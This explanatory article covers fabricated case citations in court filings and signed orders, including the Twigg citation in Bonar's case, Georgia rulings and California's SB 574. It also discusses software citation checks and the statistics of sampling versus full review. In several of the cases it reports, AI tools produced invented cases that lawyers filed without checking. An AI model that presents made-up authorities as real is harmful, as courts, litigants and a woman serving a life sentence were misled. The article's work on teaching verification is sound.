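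Torres's lawyer did not notice the problem when replying to a declaration that cited *Twigg*. After the hearing, the court asked the same lawyer to write up the order, and the draft cited both cases as the reason for refusing custody. The court commissioner signed it. Nobody raised the matter until the case reached the Court of Appeal, where Torres's second motion to revive the appeal described the cases as invented. Bonar then insisted that *Twigg* was genuine and gave a decision date and two more citations for it, all fictitious.

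The Court of Appeal ruled that the commissioner was wrong to rely on fictional cases, but it left the order in place because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it with those citations and had not objected to them. It also fined Bonar $5,000. *Twigg* had come from an article by a blogger on Reddit, and Bonar conceded that some of the other false information may have come from AI tools.

Bonar told the court she had assumed the citations were reliable because they were already in the trial court's record. Each person who accepted them made the next person less likely to check. The usual calculation, which assumes that two readers miss errors independently, would therefore have greatly overstated the protection that two lawyers and a commissioner provided.

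Other courts have signed orders with the same kind of error, often because judges ask the winning side to draft them:

- In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court vacated an order in a divorce case that relied on two fictitious cases. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes that a lawyer had apparently prepared the order.
- In *Henry County Schools v. Grant* (2026), the same court called a similar lapse "regrettable", as Berman (2026) reports in *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*.
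- In a Georgia murder case, a prosecutor largely prepared the order denying a new trial to a woman serving a life sentence, as Justice Land explains in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026). The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, identifies nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. The prosecutor admitted using AI without verifying them. Georgia's Supreme Court vacated the order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

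Opposing lawyers can't be relied on to catch fabricated citations either. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to order any payment to the other side. The other side's lawyers had not alerted the court and seemed to have learned of the problem only when the court raised it.

### What software can check in full

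Software can help check whether every case cited in a brief exists, so no one needs to rely on a sample. Free Law Project, the US non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers a service that compares each citation in a document with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. Someone then has to look up the flagged citations elsewhere, since a genuine case may be missing from the collection.

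Bonar's citation for *Twigg*, volume 34, page 926 of a series of California reports, leads to a real criminal case, *People v. Mozingo*. A program that checked only whether a case exists at that location would have passed the citation, so the program must also compare the names. The real *Teegarden* would pass both checks once someone corrected its citation, but it still would not support a ruling about a dog.

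Other mechanical checks leave a similar gap for a person to fill:

| Item | Software can check every instance for | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A case with that name at that place | Whether the case supports the point |
| Quotation | The same words in the source | Whether the surrounding text changes their meaning |
| Cross-reference | A clause with that number | Whether it is the right clause |
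| Defined term | A definition, and a list of every use | Whether every use has the same meaning |
| Text based on a precedent | Every word that differs | Whether the change follows the instructions |

Comparing the software contract with a precedent that used "shall" would reveal the change to "may". A cross-reference check would accept the reference to clause 14 because that clause exists. If the precedent also lacked a confidentiality exception, the comparison would show no difference there, and only someone who knew the instructions would notice the omission.

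Checking whether a case is still good law can require both a lookup and legal judgment. Commercial services called citators flag cases that later courts have overturned or criticised, but a lawyer may still have to decide whether the criticism affects the point in question.

### What a signing lawyer has to verify

By late 2026, courts and legislators had made the duty to check citations more explicit. The California Court of Appeal held in *Noland*, and repeated in the Kyra case, that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". The lawyer has to confirm that the case exists and that it supports the point it is cited for. The court added that judges and their staff, even if they don't use AI themselves, should also verify the citations in orders that lawyers draft for them.

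California has also made the rule a statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed limits on AI in legal practice on 30 September 2026, according to Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*, and they would normally take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, SB 574, forbids filings with citations that "an attorney responsible" has not read and verified. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* notes that an earlier version said "the attorney", so the new wording may let colleagues divide the reading.

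Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* explains that the bill requires only "reasonable steps" to verify the accuracy of AI-generated material more broadly. Those steps could include checking a sample of routine factual statements, while the "read and verified" standard applies to each citation. The bill also requires lawyers to disclose AI use in court filings and forbids them to delegate the practice of law to AI.

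Requirements elsewhere vary in scope:

- On 28 May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida, in *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, made everyone who signs a filing represent that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Courts can impose sanctions if that is untrue. The wording does not spell out whether an accurate citation must also support the point.
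- Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, of the federal court in San Francisco, has a standing order on all AI-generated content, including statements of fact. The lead trial lawyer must personally verify it, and the filing must include a certification to that effect.
- In *State v. Smith*, Nebraska's Supreme Court reaffirmed that lawyers have to verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

The State Bar of California has also proposed changes to its professional conduct rules concerning AI, and took public comments until 4 May 2026.

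### Does the duty rule out sampling?

A lawyer with a duty to read every cited authority can't meet it by reading only some of them. Captain Compliance, a company that sells compliance services, makes this point about supervisors who spot-check a junior colleague's research memo. Courts do accept samples in discovery, but there lawyers aren't vouching for each document they set aside. Sampling citations is also risky, because a lawyer who checks ten of a brief's 40 authorities at random has a 75% chance of missing a single invented one.

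Even people who read everything miss errors. Professional translators seem to find fewer than 60% of errors in one pass. Naito argues that when errors are rare, reviewers check less carefully and miss a disproportionate share of them. He also cites an estimate that, even after peer review, about one in twenty papers accepted at two major computer science conferences in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented.

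The court cases give this reply less support than they seem to. Anyone who had opened volume 34 at page 926 would have found a criminal case instead of *Twigg*. The lawyers in the Kyra case missed the fault because they never looked up the authorities, not because it was subtle. For invented cases, the duty fails mainly when people don't carry it out, and software that checks every citation can remove most of that risk at little cost.

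The reply is stronger when a cited case is real but doesn't support the point, because a tired lawyer can read an opinion and still misjudge it. Lack of time makes this worse. At 240 words a minute, a 6,000-word opinion takes 25 minutes to read, so a brief that cites 60 of them requires 25 hours of reading. A lawyer with ten hours left before the deadline can read only 24. Naito argues more generally that review becomes a formality when the work exceeds the time available, and that adding reviewers only postpones this. A simpler remedy for a lawyer is to cite fewer cases.

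Sampling can also test a full check. After one lawyer has read all 60 authorities, a colleague can reread 15 chosen at random. If three of them don't support the points they are cited for, the whole brief probably contains about a dozen bad citations, and someone should go through all 60 again. If all 15 are sound, that is only moderately reassuring, because the brief could still contain nine bad ones.
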